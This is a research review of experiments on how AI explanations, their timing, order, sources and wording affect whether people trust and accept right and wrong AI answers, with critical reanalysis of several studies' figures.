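The quality of an explanation may be hard to judge without another explanation to compare it with. Suppose an assistant says it chose the divorce headline for its "emotional tone". This sounds reasonable to a reporter who has seen no other explanation and has little idea how specific a good one would be. It seems vague when the reporter also sees an explanation that points out the writer's joke about stalking.

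When participants in the headline experiment moved from rating to ranking, both the display and the question changed. Instead of saying whether they trusted one assistant, they had to put several in order, so someone who trusted four assistants equally still had to put one first. But random choices would not have consistently favored one style, so the consistent results reflect at least a slight preference.

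Changing how options are displayed can reverse people's judgements even when the question stays the same. In another experiment that Hsee and colleagues describe, people said what salary they would pay a programmer. One candidate had written 70 programs in the relevant language and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. People who saw both candidates offered the more experienced one $33,200 and the one with better grades $31,200. People who saw only one candidate offered the more experienced one $26,800 and the one with better grades $32,700.

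Rating scales also hide differences by producing ties. In 500 comparisons of AI responses, Bansal and colleagues found that people's ratings and their direct choices matched only 40.6% of the time. In most of the mismatches, one method gave a tie and the other a preference. People favoured opposite responses under the two methods in only about 14% of cases. When the ratings tied, people picked a favourite in direct comparison about two-thirds of the time.

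Not all of those favourites reflect real differences that the ratings missed. People also disagree with one another when they use the same method. If a tie paired with a preference counts as half a match, the ratings agreed with the choices about 63% of the time, and one person's choices agreed with the majority view of three others 62.7% of the time.

People also use rating scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert judgements of aesthetic quality, some judges gave the highest or lowest score 10% of the time and others 81% of the time. Their rankings agreed more closely when they compared items in pairs. In the headline experiment, everyone rated every style, so a generous rater would have scored them all generously. But someone who gives almost everything a 4 reveals little about which style is better.

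Rating responses one at a time can still reveal differences if they are large enough. *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a similar design with replies to Reddit users who had asked for help with self-discipline. Raters with experience of giving advice saw four anonymous replies to each post, two by people and two by AI models, and scored each reply on six statements before ranking all four. Both models did better than the top-voted human reply, and GPT-4o scored better than GPT-5 on everything except avoiding flattery. This suggests that the ratings in the headline experiment were flat because the differences between its styles were small, not because people can only tell responses apart when they see them together.

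The ratings are probably a better guide to everyday trust than the rankings, as Sharma and colleagues suggest, because people normally see one response at a time. Even so, the ratings involved more comparison than everyday use does, since participants saw as many as ten other responses to the same snippet before they rated the last. Hsee and colleagues note that people who judge options in sequence may remember the earlier ones.

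A side-by-side comparison is not necessarily the more accurate judgement either. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, argues that it can give too much weight to features that hardly affect people's experience. The order of a headline and its explanation may be one such feature, since it is easy to notice when three responses appear together but easy to ignore in a single short response. An explanation that makes no sense, however, is a real defect, and comparison may help people notice it. The rankings are therefore better evidence that people can recognise a poor explanation than that they trust answer-first responses more in ordinary use.

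### Judging the same pair twice

In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed 21 crowd workers pairs of answers side by side and asked which answer in each pair they trusted more. The workers then judged the same pairs again in the same display, with only the explanations added. One answer in each pair drew on relevant documents and covered the question well. The other either covered only one aspect of the question or came from the model's memory, without documents.

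These explanations described how well an answer was supported, not how the model had reasoned. With the better answer, workers saw the supporting passages, links from statements to their sources, or a note that the answer covered several aspects of the topic. With the worse one, they saw a notice that the answer had "no traceable origin", that its claims lacked verifiable references, or that it might have missed certain points.

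Workers trusted the better answer more than the worse one in 84 of 300 comparisons (28%) before seeing the explanations and in 165 (55%) afterwards. In 69 cases, they switched from the worse answer to the better one. Links between statements and sources produced 27 of these switches, lists of supporting passages 23, and notes about coverage 19.

The improvement is large, but the explanations nearly told workers which answer to choose. It is more surprising that workers still didn't choose the better answer in 45% of comparisons. Their comments help explain why. Some preferred the worse answer because it was clearer or gave more practical advice. Others didn't care about citations when the question was a matter of opinion, such as which Marvel film is best.

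The study was also small. Six of the workers completed all five sets of questions and made 180 of the 300 judgements. No group judged the pairs twice without explanations, so some people might have changed their minds just from looking again. Łajewska and Balog measured stated trust, as Sharma and colleagues did, and did not ask anyone to act on an answer.

People can tell that a notice saying an answer has no traceable origin is a bad sign, even without a second answer for comparison. Such a notice might therefore affect trust in ordinary use more than the subtler differences between the headline explanations did. The study did not test this, because workers always saw two answers. It also did not vary the placement of explanations or include false ones. A false claim that an answer was well sourced might have persuaded people just as easily.

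## Experiments on when the explanation is shown

Changing when an explanation appears has had no consistent effect on whether people accept AI answers. Asking people to make their own decision first reduced overreliance in the 2021 meal experiment, but made no difference in one later experiment and increased overreliance in another. Giving people reasons without an answer has changed their behaviour more, but in one experiment they went against the AI more often both when it was right and when it was wrong.

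### At once, after a delay or on request

Sun and colleagues asked 68 people to check facts with the help of a language model. In each of six rounds, participants typed in a set question, read the model's answer and its rationale (the reasons for the answer), and accepted or rejected the answer. One group saw the rationale with the answer. A second saw it after a short delay, which was longer for longer rationales. The third had to click a button to see it. The answer itself was not delayed, whereas the meal experiment delayed both the AI's suggestion and its explanation.

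People accepted 89% of the answers when the rationale appeared at once, 95% when it came after a delay and 88% when they had to press a button to see it. These differences were not statistically significant, and trust and confidence also barely differed. But each group had only 22 or 23 people. Judging by how much individuals varied, the true acceptance rate with a delay could be anywhere from 2 percentage points lower to 16 points higher than with a button.

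The questions also left little room for explanations to change people's judgments. One asked whether Miami is on the American West Coast, and most people would accept the model's "no" whatever explanation came with it. The model's answers were probably all right, since both the correct and the flawed rationales accompanied the answer from an existing fact-checking dataset. If so, every rejection was underreliance, and the experiment cannot show whether a delay or a button protects people from wrong answers. Sun and colleagues also do not report how often people clicked the button. If few did, that group mostly judged answers without seeing a rationale.

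The content of the rationales mattered more than their timing. Every participant saw three correct rationales and three flawed ones. The flawed Miami rationale placed the city in California and on the Atlantic, but still reached the right conclusion. Acceptance was 94% with correct rationales and 86% with flawed ones. A closing sentence about certainty made at least as much difference. Acceptance was 96% when that sentence expressed confidence, 84% when it expressed doubt and 91% when there was no such sentence. The researchers added these sentences equally to correct and flawed rationales, so the confidence or doubt did not indicate whether the reasoning was sound.

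Participants said they used the rationales to check the model's logic, especially on unfamiliar subjects. Some became wary when the reasoning did not match the answer, and one said that a mistake in any step would make them distrust the answer. But participants usually accepted answers with flawed rationales, which was sensible if the answer was right and they could confirm it from general knowledge. Several wanted a short summary first, with the full reasoning available if they needed it.

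People may ask for more information because they are unsure or suspicious. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) asked people whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. The AI gave a verdict and sometimes a similarity score, but no written reasons, so these experiments are only indirect evidence about explanations.

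In one experiment, 80 people either saw the AI's verdict automatically or had to press a key to see it. When they had to press the key, they did so for about 27% of the pairs, and then followed the verdict more often than when it appeared automatically. In a second experiment, 77 people always saw the verdict, and the similarity score either appeared automatically or required a key press. They requested the score for only 12.6% of pairs, and when they did, they agreed with the AI less often than when the score appeared automatically. Kokje and colleagues suggest that people requested the verdict when they were undecided and the score when they already doubted the verdict.

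Neither kind of button changed overall accuracy. The paper says that showing scores on request reduced overreliance, but people who asked for the score did not do significantly better than the others when the AI was wrong, and they did worse when it was right.

### Before or after the AI's output

In *When to Explain?*, Chen, Liao and Sundar (2024) gave 303 people explanations before an AI system's output, after it, or both. The system's performance was biased for some participants and unbiased for others. Explanations before the output seemed most valuable when the system was biased, while explanations after it seemed better when the system was unbiased. Whether or not the system was biased, people who saw both explanations tended to feel that their trust was better calibrated (closer to what the system's performance justified), despite concerns that the explanations repeated each other.

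These results are about people's perceptions, so they provide little evidence about reliance. The concerns about repetition suggest that the two explanations had similar content. If so, the differences probably came from timing.

Perhaps an early explanation prepares people for a biased output but only gives them more to read when the output is unbiased. The finding is hard to apply because a developer would have to know in advance whether the system was biased, and a developer who knew it was would do better to fix the bias than to move the explanation.

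### After the reader's own decision

In a two-step workflow, people make their own decision, then see the AI's suggestion and can change their minds. In a one-step workflow, they see the suggestion immediately.

*Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) compared the two workflows. Its 300 participants imagined working in a university's student support office and predicted whether each student would graduate or drop out, based on the student's grades, family background and tuition debts. In an earlier trial, people got about 70% of such cases right on their own. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases (73%), so people could not do much better by following it. Half of the participants used each workflow, and half of each group saw an explanation that highlighted the three facts about the student that best fitted the AI's prediction.

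People who decided first accepted more of the AI's wrong suggestions than people who saw the suggestion immediately, the opposite of what happened in the meal experiment. But there were only four wrong suggestions, the same for everyone, so something peculiar to the four students they concerned could have affected the result.

The workflow did not directly affect how much people said they trusted the AI, but explanations increased trust only in the two-step workflow. Researchers who test explanations in only one workflow could therefore reach a conclusion that doesn't hold in the other. Spillner and colleagues also found only a weak correlation between trust and reliance.

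The explanations in this experiment were unfaithful by design. The researchers chose the AI's answers in advance, picked at random which ones would be wrong, and then found the facts that best supported each answer. Participants who saw explanations therefore saw the best available support for each wrong answer, which may have made the mistakes harder to notice.

Many participants barely looked at the explanations. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, analysed the people who had used the two-step workflow, along with new groups who saw explanations as text or bar charts. In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation stage. In the explanation for one student, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong option. Of those who saw this explanation, 87% did not follow the instruction. Most probably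 missed it, though a few may have read it and refused. They had all chosen the same answer as the AI for that student, so they had little reason to read further.

Participants got 65.5% of cases right before they saw the AI's suggestion and 72.3% afterwards. The AI was right in 73% of cases, so participants would have done about as well by accepting every suggestion.

Kokje and colleagues tested a version of the two-step workflow that showed the AI's verdict only when it contradicted the person's first decision. The 86 participants changed their minds in 44% of these disagreements. The paper's reported totals imply that they switched about 59% of the time when the AI was right and 16% of the time when it was wrong, so they were fairly good at telling correct verdicts from wrong ones.

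But this workflow gives no warning when a person and the AI make the same mistake. When these cases are included, people's final decisions matched 38% of the AI's wrong verdicts, compared with 28% when they saw every verdict immediately. The researchers' conclusion that late advice can reduce overreliance holds only for the cases in which people saw the advice. Overall accuracy was similar in the two workflows, and in the two-step version it was 93.2%, slightly above the AI's 92.5%.

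In both of these experiments, the AI's output was the same whatever the person had decided. An explanation shown after the decision can also respond to it. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. The 628 participants chose exercises for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI suggests pilates. An ordinary explanation lists the merits of pilates for her. A contrastive explanation compares pilates with an alternative, such as resistance training, which may build more muscle but does less for flexibility.

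Before deciding, one group saw a contrastive explanation, which compared the AI's suggestion with the exercise most people would be likely to choose. Another group chose an exercise first, then saw an explanation that compared the AI's suggestion with their own choice. When the AI was wrong, people's answers matched its suggestion 58% of the time in the first group and 59% in the second. The rate was also 58% when people saw ordinary explanations before deciding.

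Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the late explanations were unusually persuasive because they showed people why their own choice was worse, and that their persuasiveness cancelled the benefit of deciding first. The experiment can't confirm this, because no group saw an ordinary explanation after deciding.

Another possible reason is that when the researchers made the AI fail, it always suggested the exercise that a model of ordinary people's choices ranked highest. Some people who decided first must have chosen that wrong answer before they saw the AI's suggestion. The system then showed them an explanation supporting their choice, and if they kept their answer, it counted as overreliance.

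People also disliked receiving the explanation afterwards. They felt less competent, less free in their choices and less connected to the AI than people who saw a contrastive explanation first.

A more detailed workflow asks people to judge the intermediate steps before they give a final answer. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) tested this in fact-checking and found no significant effect on trust. How well the workflow worked depended on how accurately people judged the steps.

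### Reasons without an answer

In Gajos and Mamykina (2022), *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, participants decided which of two meals contained more of a nutrient, such as fat. Each question depended on one fact, for example that avocados are high in fat. Participants answered three questions about each fact: one before receiving help, one with help, and one afterwards to test whether they had learned it.

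The researchers measured improvement as a share of the possible improvement. If a person's score rose, the gain was (later score − first score) / (1 − first score), so going from 50% to 75% counts as 0.5. If it fell, they divided the change by the first score instead. Each row of the table is a separate experiment. The last column shows the gain on questions where the same participants had no AI help and learned only whether their answers were right.

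| What the AI provided | Gain while using the help | Gain on the later question | Later gain without AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and reasons | 0.341 | 0.206 | 0.189 |
| Answer and reasons, after the person's own decision | 0.391 | 0.121 | 0.157 |
| Reasons only | 0.422 | 0.342 | 0.138 |

All three kinds of help improved people's answers at the time, but only reasons without an answer helped people learn significantly more than they did with no AI help. Gajos and Mamykina repeated that experiment with 270 new participants and got the same result.

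Showing only the reasons worked well partly because the reasons nearly revealed the answer. Someone who has just read that avocados are high in fat can find the meal with avocado in it. The AI was always right, so the experiments could not measure overreliance. A green arrow pointed to the reasons when they appeared alone but to the answer in the other designs, which may have affected what people read.

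A related approach, evaluative AI, provides evidence for and against each option without recommending one. In *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024), 302 people saw six facts about each house, such as its age and location, and judged whether it would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group also saw the AI's prediction and the evidence about it. A second saw the same evidence without the prediction. A third saw the evidence about all three price levels, also without a prediction.

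The system calculated the weight of each piece of evidence as log[P(x | h) / P(x | not h)], where x is a fact about the house and h is a price level. For example, being new has a positive weight for "high" if new houses are more common among expensive homes than among the rest. A negative weight means the fact is evidence against that price level.

The AI predicted the wrong price for half of the 12 houses. The rates of agreement below are calculated from the overreliance and underreliance that Le and colleagues report. Two groups never saw the AI's prediction, so for them agreement means only that they chose the same price as the AI.

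| What people saw | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 82.2% | 73.9% | 8.3 points |
| Evidence only, prediction hidden | 58.8% | 54.2% | 4.5 points |
| Evidence on all three prices | 75.6% | 53.3% | 22.3 points |

Hiding the prediction reduced agreement with the AI's wrong predictions by about 20 points, but it reduced agreement with correct ones by more. People followed the AI less but did not get better at telling when it was right. People who saw evidence on all three prices avoided just as many of the AI's mistakes and still agreed with most of its correct predictions.

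In a follow-up, 95 participants explained their choices in writing. Those who saw evidence for a hidden prediction often ignored it, apparently because they could not tell which price it supported. The link between avocados and fat is much easier to see, which may be why reasons alone worked better in the nutrition experiments. Evidence on every option could still mislead people. For one house, it clearly pointed to a medium price and everyone chose medium, but the right answer was high.

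In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024), participants estimated the chance that each of four people earned more than the median income, based on 20 personal characteristics. The evaluative group could click one button for evidence in favour and another for evidence against. This group did not make significantly better estimates and engaged only superficially with the evidence.

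Kornowicz points out that the income question had a more objective answer than the house-price question, that the bonus for each judgement was higher, and that people saw no evidence unless they asked for it. In the house-price experiment, the evidence about one price level was visible from the start, which could have influenced people's choices.

The number of options may also matter. With two options, evidence that someone earns more than the median is also evidence that they don't earn less, so looking at the second option adds nothing. With three prices, evidence against "high" leaves open whether the price is low or medium, so people learn something by looking at the other options. The income experiment also collected only four judgements from each person, compared with 12 in the house-price experiment, so chance had more influence on each person's score. The two results therefore conflict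 less than they seem to.

### Anchoring, commitment and effort

Researchers have suggested anchoring as one reason why timing might matter. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer or figure a person sees. If it causes overreliance, hiding the AI's answer should reduce overreliance. The house-price results fit this, since agreement with wrong predictions fell from 74% to about 54%. But people can't choose to follow a prediction they can't see, so agreement could have fallen even without anchoring.

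The face-matching results suggest that anchoring was weak in that task. People who immediately saw a wrong verdict agreed with it 28% of the time, while those who made a first decision without seeing it gave the same wrong answer 26% of the time. However, people got about 88% of the pairs right without help, and an early verdict may have more influence when people have less idea of the answer themselves.

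A second possible mechanism is commitment. People who have already stated a view may defend it, which would protect them from wrong advice but also make them reject correct advice. When the AI correctly disputed a face-matching decision, people kept their own wrong answer about 41% of the time. Spillner and colleagues also cite a study in which veterinary radiologists agreed with an AI less often if they had decided first. But commitment can't explain why the student-support participants accepted more wrong suggestions after making their own decisions. They were guessing about strangers, so they may not have felt strongly about their answers.

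People also pay more attention to the AI's argument when it disagrees with them. In the 2025 analysis by Spillner and colleagues, people took almost twice as long to make their final decision when the AI disagreed with them as when it agreed. The extra attention helps if the AI is right, but a convincing explanation for a wrong answer may persuade someone to give up a correct one. This could explain how deciding first can increase overreliance, but none of these experiments tested this directly.

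The third proposed mechanism is effort. People can use an answer without thinking about the reasons for it, but when they receive only the reasons, they have to work out what follows. The nutrition experiments support this, although they measured learning rather than effort. Gajos and Mamykina note that deciding first may reduce overreliance in a different way, by making people think harder about what they already know rather than about the AI's reasons.

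People can pay attention to an explanation even when they can see the answer. In the exercise experiment, people who saw the AI's suggestion and the contrast with a common choice scored 47% on a later test without help, compared with 39% for people who saw ordinary explanations. The first group did not find the task more demanding, but they accepted the AI's wrong suggestions just as often as the second group. Learning from an explanation evidently doesn't make people better at noticing when it supports the wrong answer.

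Time spent is a poor measure of useful effort. In the student-support task, people's final decisions were right 75.1% of the time when they took less than two seconds and 66.8% of the time when they took more than 20 seconds, probably because they took longer over hard cases. The house-price groups each took roughly 18 minutes, despite their different results.

### The order of a single written response

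None of these experiments swapped the order of a written answer and its reasons. In the fact-checking experiment, the rationale appeared only with or after the answer. The two-step workflows moved the AI's answer and explanation together, and the evaluative systems removed the answer. Chen and colleagues came closest, but they measured what people thought of the system rather than whether people accepted its outputs.

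Sharma and colleagues varied the order within the text, but they generated a new response for each version and measured trust. When studies compare reasoning traces with answer-first justifications, the explanations usually differ in length and content as well as position.

Anchoring would make people more likely to accept an answer that comes before the reasons for it. Putting the reasons first might let readers form their own view, but only if they stop to think before reading on, and many wouldn't. When the whole response appears at once, readers can skip straight to the answer, and those who spend less than five seconds on an explanation may well do so. Order might matter more when the text appears gradually, because readers then have to wait for the second part.

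## Experiments that pair explanations with right and wrong answers

When an assistant explains its answers, people usually accept more of them, often including more of the wrong ones. Experiments that mix right and wrong answers can show whether explanations also help people tell the two apart. Most of the explanations tested gave little or no clear help with this. The ones that helped most were quick to check.

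### Telling help from persuasion

In the basic design, researchers select some right and some wrong AI answers and show them, with or without an explanation, to people who don't know which are wrong. If all the answers were right, an explanation that made people accept everything would look like a success.

Acceptance of right answers and acceptance of wrong answers are the shares of the AI's right and wrong answers that people accept. Acceptance of wrong answers measures overreliance. The gap is acceptance of right answers minus acceptance of wrong answers, and it shows how well people tell right answers from wrong ones. The gap is zero for someone who accepts every answer, and zero on average for someone who decides by tossing a coin.

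Suppose people accept 60% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones when they see no explanation, a gap of 10 points. If an explanation raises these rates to 75% and 65%, the gap stays the same, and the explanation has only made people accept more answers, whether right or wrong. If the rates become 75% and 45%, the gap grows to 30 points, and the explanation has helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

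False trust, a measure from the exam-problem study by Palod and colleagues, is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If R and W are the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, and p is the share of the AI's answers that are right, then:

false trust = (1 − p)W / [pR + (1 − p)W]

When half of the answers are right, this simplifies to W / (R + W). If people accept 60% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, false trust is about 45%. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the same acceptance rates would give only about 8%. Researchers often make half of the answers wrong, so false trust is much higher in their experiments than it would be with a good assistant, but it is still useful for comparing groups within one experiment.

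### General-knowledge questions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, first watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer three questions each. ChatGPT's first response was right in 34 of the 48 cases and wrong in 13, and it gave no answer in the other. People's final answers agreed with the first response in 33 of the 34 cases where it was right and in nine of the 13 where it was wrong.

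The participants then tried the same questions again with suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain why its answer might be wrong. They gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight.

Sources and contradictions were more useful. Across both rounds, people gave the right answer 11 times after ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in seven of those cases they had checked its sources. One question was how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on every square. ChatGPT used the wrong board size, and the participant accepted its answer at first, then found the mistake by checking the sources. Another participant noticed that ChatGPT had given two different dates for Tesla's first car, and kept asking questions until they found the right answer.

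Kim and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment with 308 people. Each person answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, with help from a fictional assistant called Theta. Theta's answers varied in whether they were right, whether they came with an explanation, and whether they came with links to three sources, and each person saw each of the eight combinations once. The researchers chose each answer first, then produced the explanation by asking ChatGPT why that answer was correct, whether or not it was.

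| What people saw | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

The negative gaps come from the choice of questions. In a pilot study, fewer than half of the people answered each question correctly, which is worse than guessing. So the wrong answers tended to be the ones people already found more believable.

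When responses cited no sources, adding an explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 11.0 points and of wrong ones by 4.6. When they cited sources, it raised acceptance by 6.5 and 8.7 points. Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations increase reliance whether or not the answer is right. In support of this, people rated explained right and wrong answers as almost equally well justified, averaging 5.52 and 5.51 on a seven-point scale. People were also much less likely to want to ask a follow-up question when they saw an explanation, even if the answer was wrong.

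Persuasive explanations can still help people make more correct decisions if the AI is usually right. On these figures, if the AI is right with probability p, adding an explanation to a bare answer changes the share of correct decisions by 11.0p − 4.6(1 − p) points, which is an improvement when p is above about 29%. When sources are already present, the change is 6.5p − 8.7(1 − p) points, an improvement when p is above about 57%. With an assistant that is right 90% of the time, explanations would therefore improve users' decisions overall in both cases, but users would catch fewer of its mistakes.

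Showing sources made people accept fewer wrong answers without making them accept fewer right ones. Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of this benefit. People accepted 76.9% of wrong answers shown with both, almost as many as when they saw the answer alone.

People clicked on at least one source link in about a quarter of the cases where links were available, and 189 of the 308 never clicked on any. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked still accepted the wrong answer in most cases. They gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't click. Some of this difference may be because careful people click more.

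Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. People still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions probably helped people reject wrong answers, and some participants mentioned them. But they occurred in only three questions, and Kim and colleagues did not assign them at random, so those questions may have differed in other ways.

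### Traces, summaries and justifications

Kim and colleagues tested the effect of including an explanation. Palod and colleagues compared different kinds of explanation, using exam problems that participants mostly couldn't solve. Each person judged eight AI answers, four right and four wrong, and earned a 25-cent bonus for each correct judgement. Each of the five groups had 25 people.

A reasoning model, DeepSeek R1, produced the answers and the reasoning traces. GPT-4o-mini summarized each trace in fewer than 250 words. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the answer-first justifications and the two-sided explanations, which argue both for and against the AI's answer.

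| What people saw | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Gap | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | 41.9% |
| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | 43.6% |
| Answer-first justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 40.9% |

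The paper's results do not support its conclusion that traces and answer-first justifications persuade people without informing them and that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The gap was more than twice as large with every kind of explanation as with none, and it was slightly larger with traces than with two-sided explanations. False trust was highest among people who saw no explanation.

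Palod and colleagues also say that only the two-sided explanation led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the group without explanations, but reasoning summaries had the same effect. Traces raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and hardly changed acceptance of wrong ones. Only the answer-first justification raised both rates, and it raised the rate for right answers much more.

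A footnote in the paper suggests that false trust was highest among participants who saw no explanations because they knew too little to judge an answer on its own. That is probably true, but the other groups had similar knowledge, so if they did better, it was probably because the explanations helped.

It is also possible that none of them helped. The paper says that traces and justifications "significantly increased" false trust, but it reports no significance tests for these comparisons. Each acceptance rate comes from only about 100 judgements. Even if the judgements were independent, the margin of error for the difference between two groups' gaps would be about 19 points, which is larger than any difference in the table (the largest is about 15). The results therefore contradict the claim that only two-sided explanations help, but they are too uncertain to show that the other kinds do.

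Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they could solve the problem. When they said they could not, they judged 58.9% of answers correctly with a trace, 56.7% with a two-sided explanation and 46.7% with no explanation. When they thought they might solve it given more time, they did best with two-sided explanations, judging 64.0% of answers correctly, against 61.7% with traces. These comparisons use even fewer judgements, so they are not a good reason to prefer either kind of explanation over the other.

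### The most helpful explanation came from another model

After each judgement, Palod and colleagues asked participants whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. People said yes for 83.0% of the answer-first justifications, 72.4% of the two-sided explanations, 64.0% of the summaries and 56.5% of the traces.

People felt they learned most about the AI's reasoning from the answer-first justifications, but these could have described how R1 reached its answers only by coincidence. V3 wrote them from only the problem, R1's answer and an instruction to explain why the answer was correct. R1's traces may not have been faithful either, but R1 at least generated them before answering.

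Readability is a likely reason. The justifications were limited to 250 words and went straight to the conclusion. In one example, about an integral, the trace repeats the derivation of a rule, keeps returning to whether the rule applies, and ends with notes on how to format the answer. The justification is a tidy proof using a similar method.

Participants accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found the trace helpful, compared with 35.6% when they found it unhelpful. Their judgments were correct 55.8% of the time when they found the trace helpful and 66.7% of the time when they found it unhelpful. Satisfying traces may mislead people, but participants' judgments may also have influenced their ratings, since they rated the trace after judging the answer. Someone who has just rejected an answer is unlikely to praise the reasoning behind it.

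### Arguments against the answer

In the exam experiment, people accepted 57.3% of answers overall, both with two-sided explanations and with none. So two-sided explanations don't seem to have made people more doubtful of answers in general, which is one way they could reduce overreliance. If the explanations had an effect, they changed which answers people accepted.

However, the arguments against an answer were not always informative. In the integral example, R1's answer is right. The case against it lists mistakes that someone might make, such as forgetting to halve a result, but the solution contains no such mistake. A reader who can't do the calculation can't tell whether these warnings apply.

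Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested similar explanations and varied when people saw them. Their counter-explanations supported the AI's answer but added one or two reasons why it might be wrong. Graduates answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed fictional patients from lists of symptoms. For each case, participants made their own decision, saw the AI's advice and decided again. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

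Trust strongly predicted whether doctors who had disagreed with the AI's diagnosis then switched to it. When the diagnosis was wrong, they switched to it 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. When it was right, they rejected it 68% of the time if their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

The researchers then showed counter-explanations only when a person's trust was high. In those cases, overreliance fell by 10% to 23%, and decisions became more accurate. They showed ordinary supporting explanations only when trust was low, which reduced underreliance by 13% to 31%. All the improvements from counter-explanations and most of those from supporting explanations were statistically significant.

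Showing either kind of explanation every time was less useful. Always showing supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate overall. When the AI was overconfident, always showing counter-explanations made people's decisions worse when they trusted it most. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people pay less attention to counter-explanations that always appear.

This approach would be hard to use in an assistant, because it requires knowing how much the user trusts the assistant at each moment. The researchers tried to estimate trust from people's behaviour but could not do so accurately. The comparison is also imperfect because explanations can change people's trust, so the people who reported high or low trust in one group may have differed from those who reported the same level in another.

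### When the reader knows something the AI doesn't

People sometimes have information that an AI lacks, which gives them good reason to overrule some of its answers even when it reasons soundly from the information it has. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) studied this situation with 752 people who played hiring managers.

Each participant considered 40 candidates. For each one, they decided whether to hire, saw the AI's recommendation and decided again. For the first 20 candidates, both the participant and the AI had scores for education and experience. For the last 20, the participant also had a score for personality, which mattered more to the right decision than either of the other scores. The researchers told participants that the AI did not have this score.

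One group saw only the recommendation. Another saw one brief reason for it, and a third saw three reasons.

| What people saw | Agreed with AI, same information | Agreed with AI, extra score | Accuracy gain from extra score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief reasoning | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive reasoning | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

The extra score made every group more accurate, but it helped people less if they had seen the AI's reasoning. Those people also still agreed with the AI more often, even though they knew it was missing the most important fact. Chen and colleagues conclude that the reasoning led people to use less of their own knowledge.

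The effect is real but modest, and part of it may come from the earlier rounds. The AI judged better than people when both had the same information, so following it more closely made people slightly more accurate, which left them less room to improve later.

Participants made their own decision before they saw the AI's reasoning, so deciding first didn't prevent the effect. The reasoning appeared word by word, with the recommendation at the end, and reading the reasons first evidently didn't make people critical enough to resist the recommendation. No group read the same reasons after the recommendation, so the experiment can't show whether the order mattered.

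The researchers used a prompt to rewrite Gemini's reasoning as a short first-person account that sounded as if the decision was still open, but every version argued steadily towards the recommendation. A raw trace that considered both options might be less persuasive, or might at least remind people what the AI had not taken into account.

### Persuasive wording and length

Even plain explanations can persuade people. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a more forceful style persuades them further. Half of the 320 participants predicted whether students would pass a course, and half predicted whether people earned more than a certain amount. They saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right in roughly 70% of cases, either alone or with a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.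 The explanations were of similar length.

Only neutral explanations led people to follow the AI significantly more often than the prediction alone did. The researchers had expected reliance to rise with persuasiveness, but somewhat persuasive wording had a weaker effect, and reliance appeared to drop again with the extreme version. The extreme explanations contained exaggerated and manipulative language, which may have put people off. People also took longer to decide after reading them.

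None of the explanations made people's decisions detectably more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggests this is because much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. If an AI is right 70% of the time, a 7-point rise in acceptance of its wrong answers cancels out the accuracy gained from a 3-point rise in acceptance of its right ones. The problem occurred even though participants learned after every decision whether they had been right.

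In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) varied the length of explanations and how certain they sounded. Their 301 participants read a model's answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The models had chosen their answers before they wrote the explanations. The researchers chose questions that varied widely in difficulty for the models, which were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

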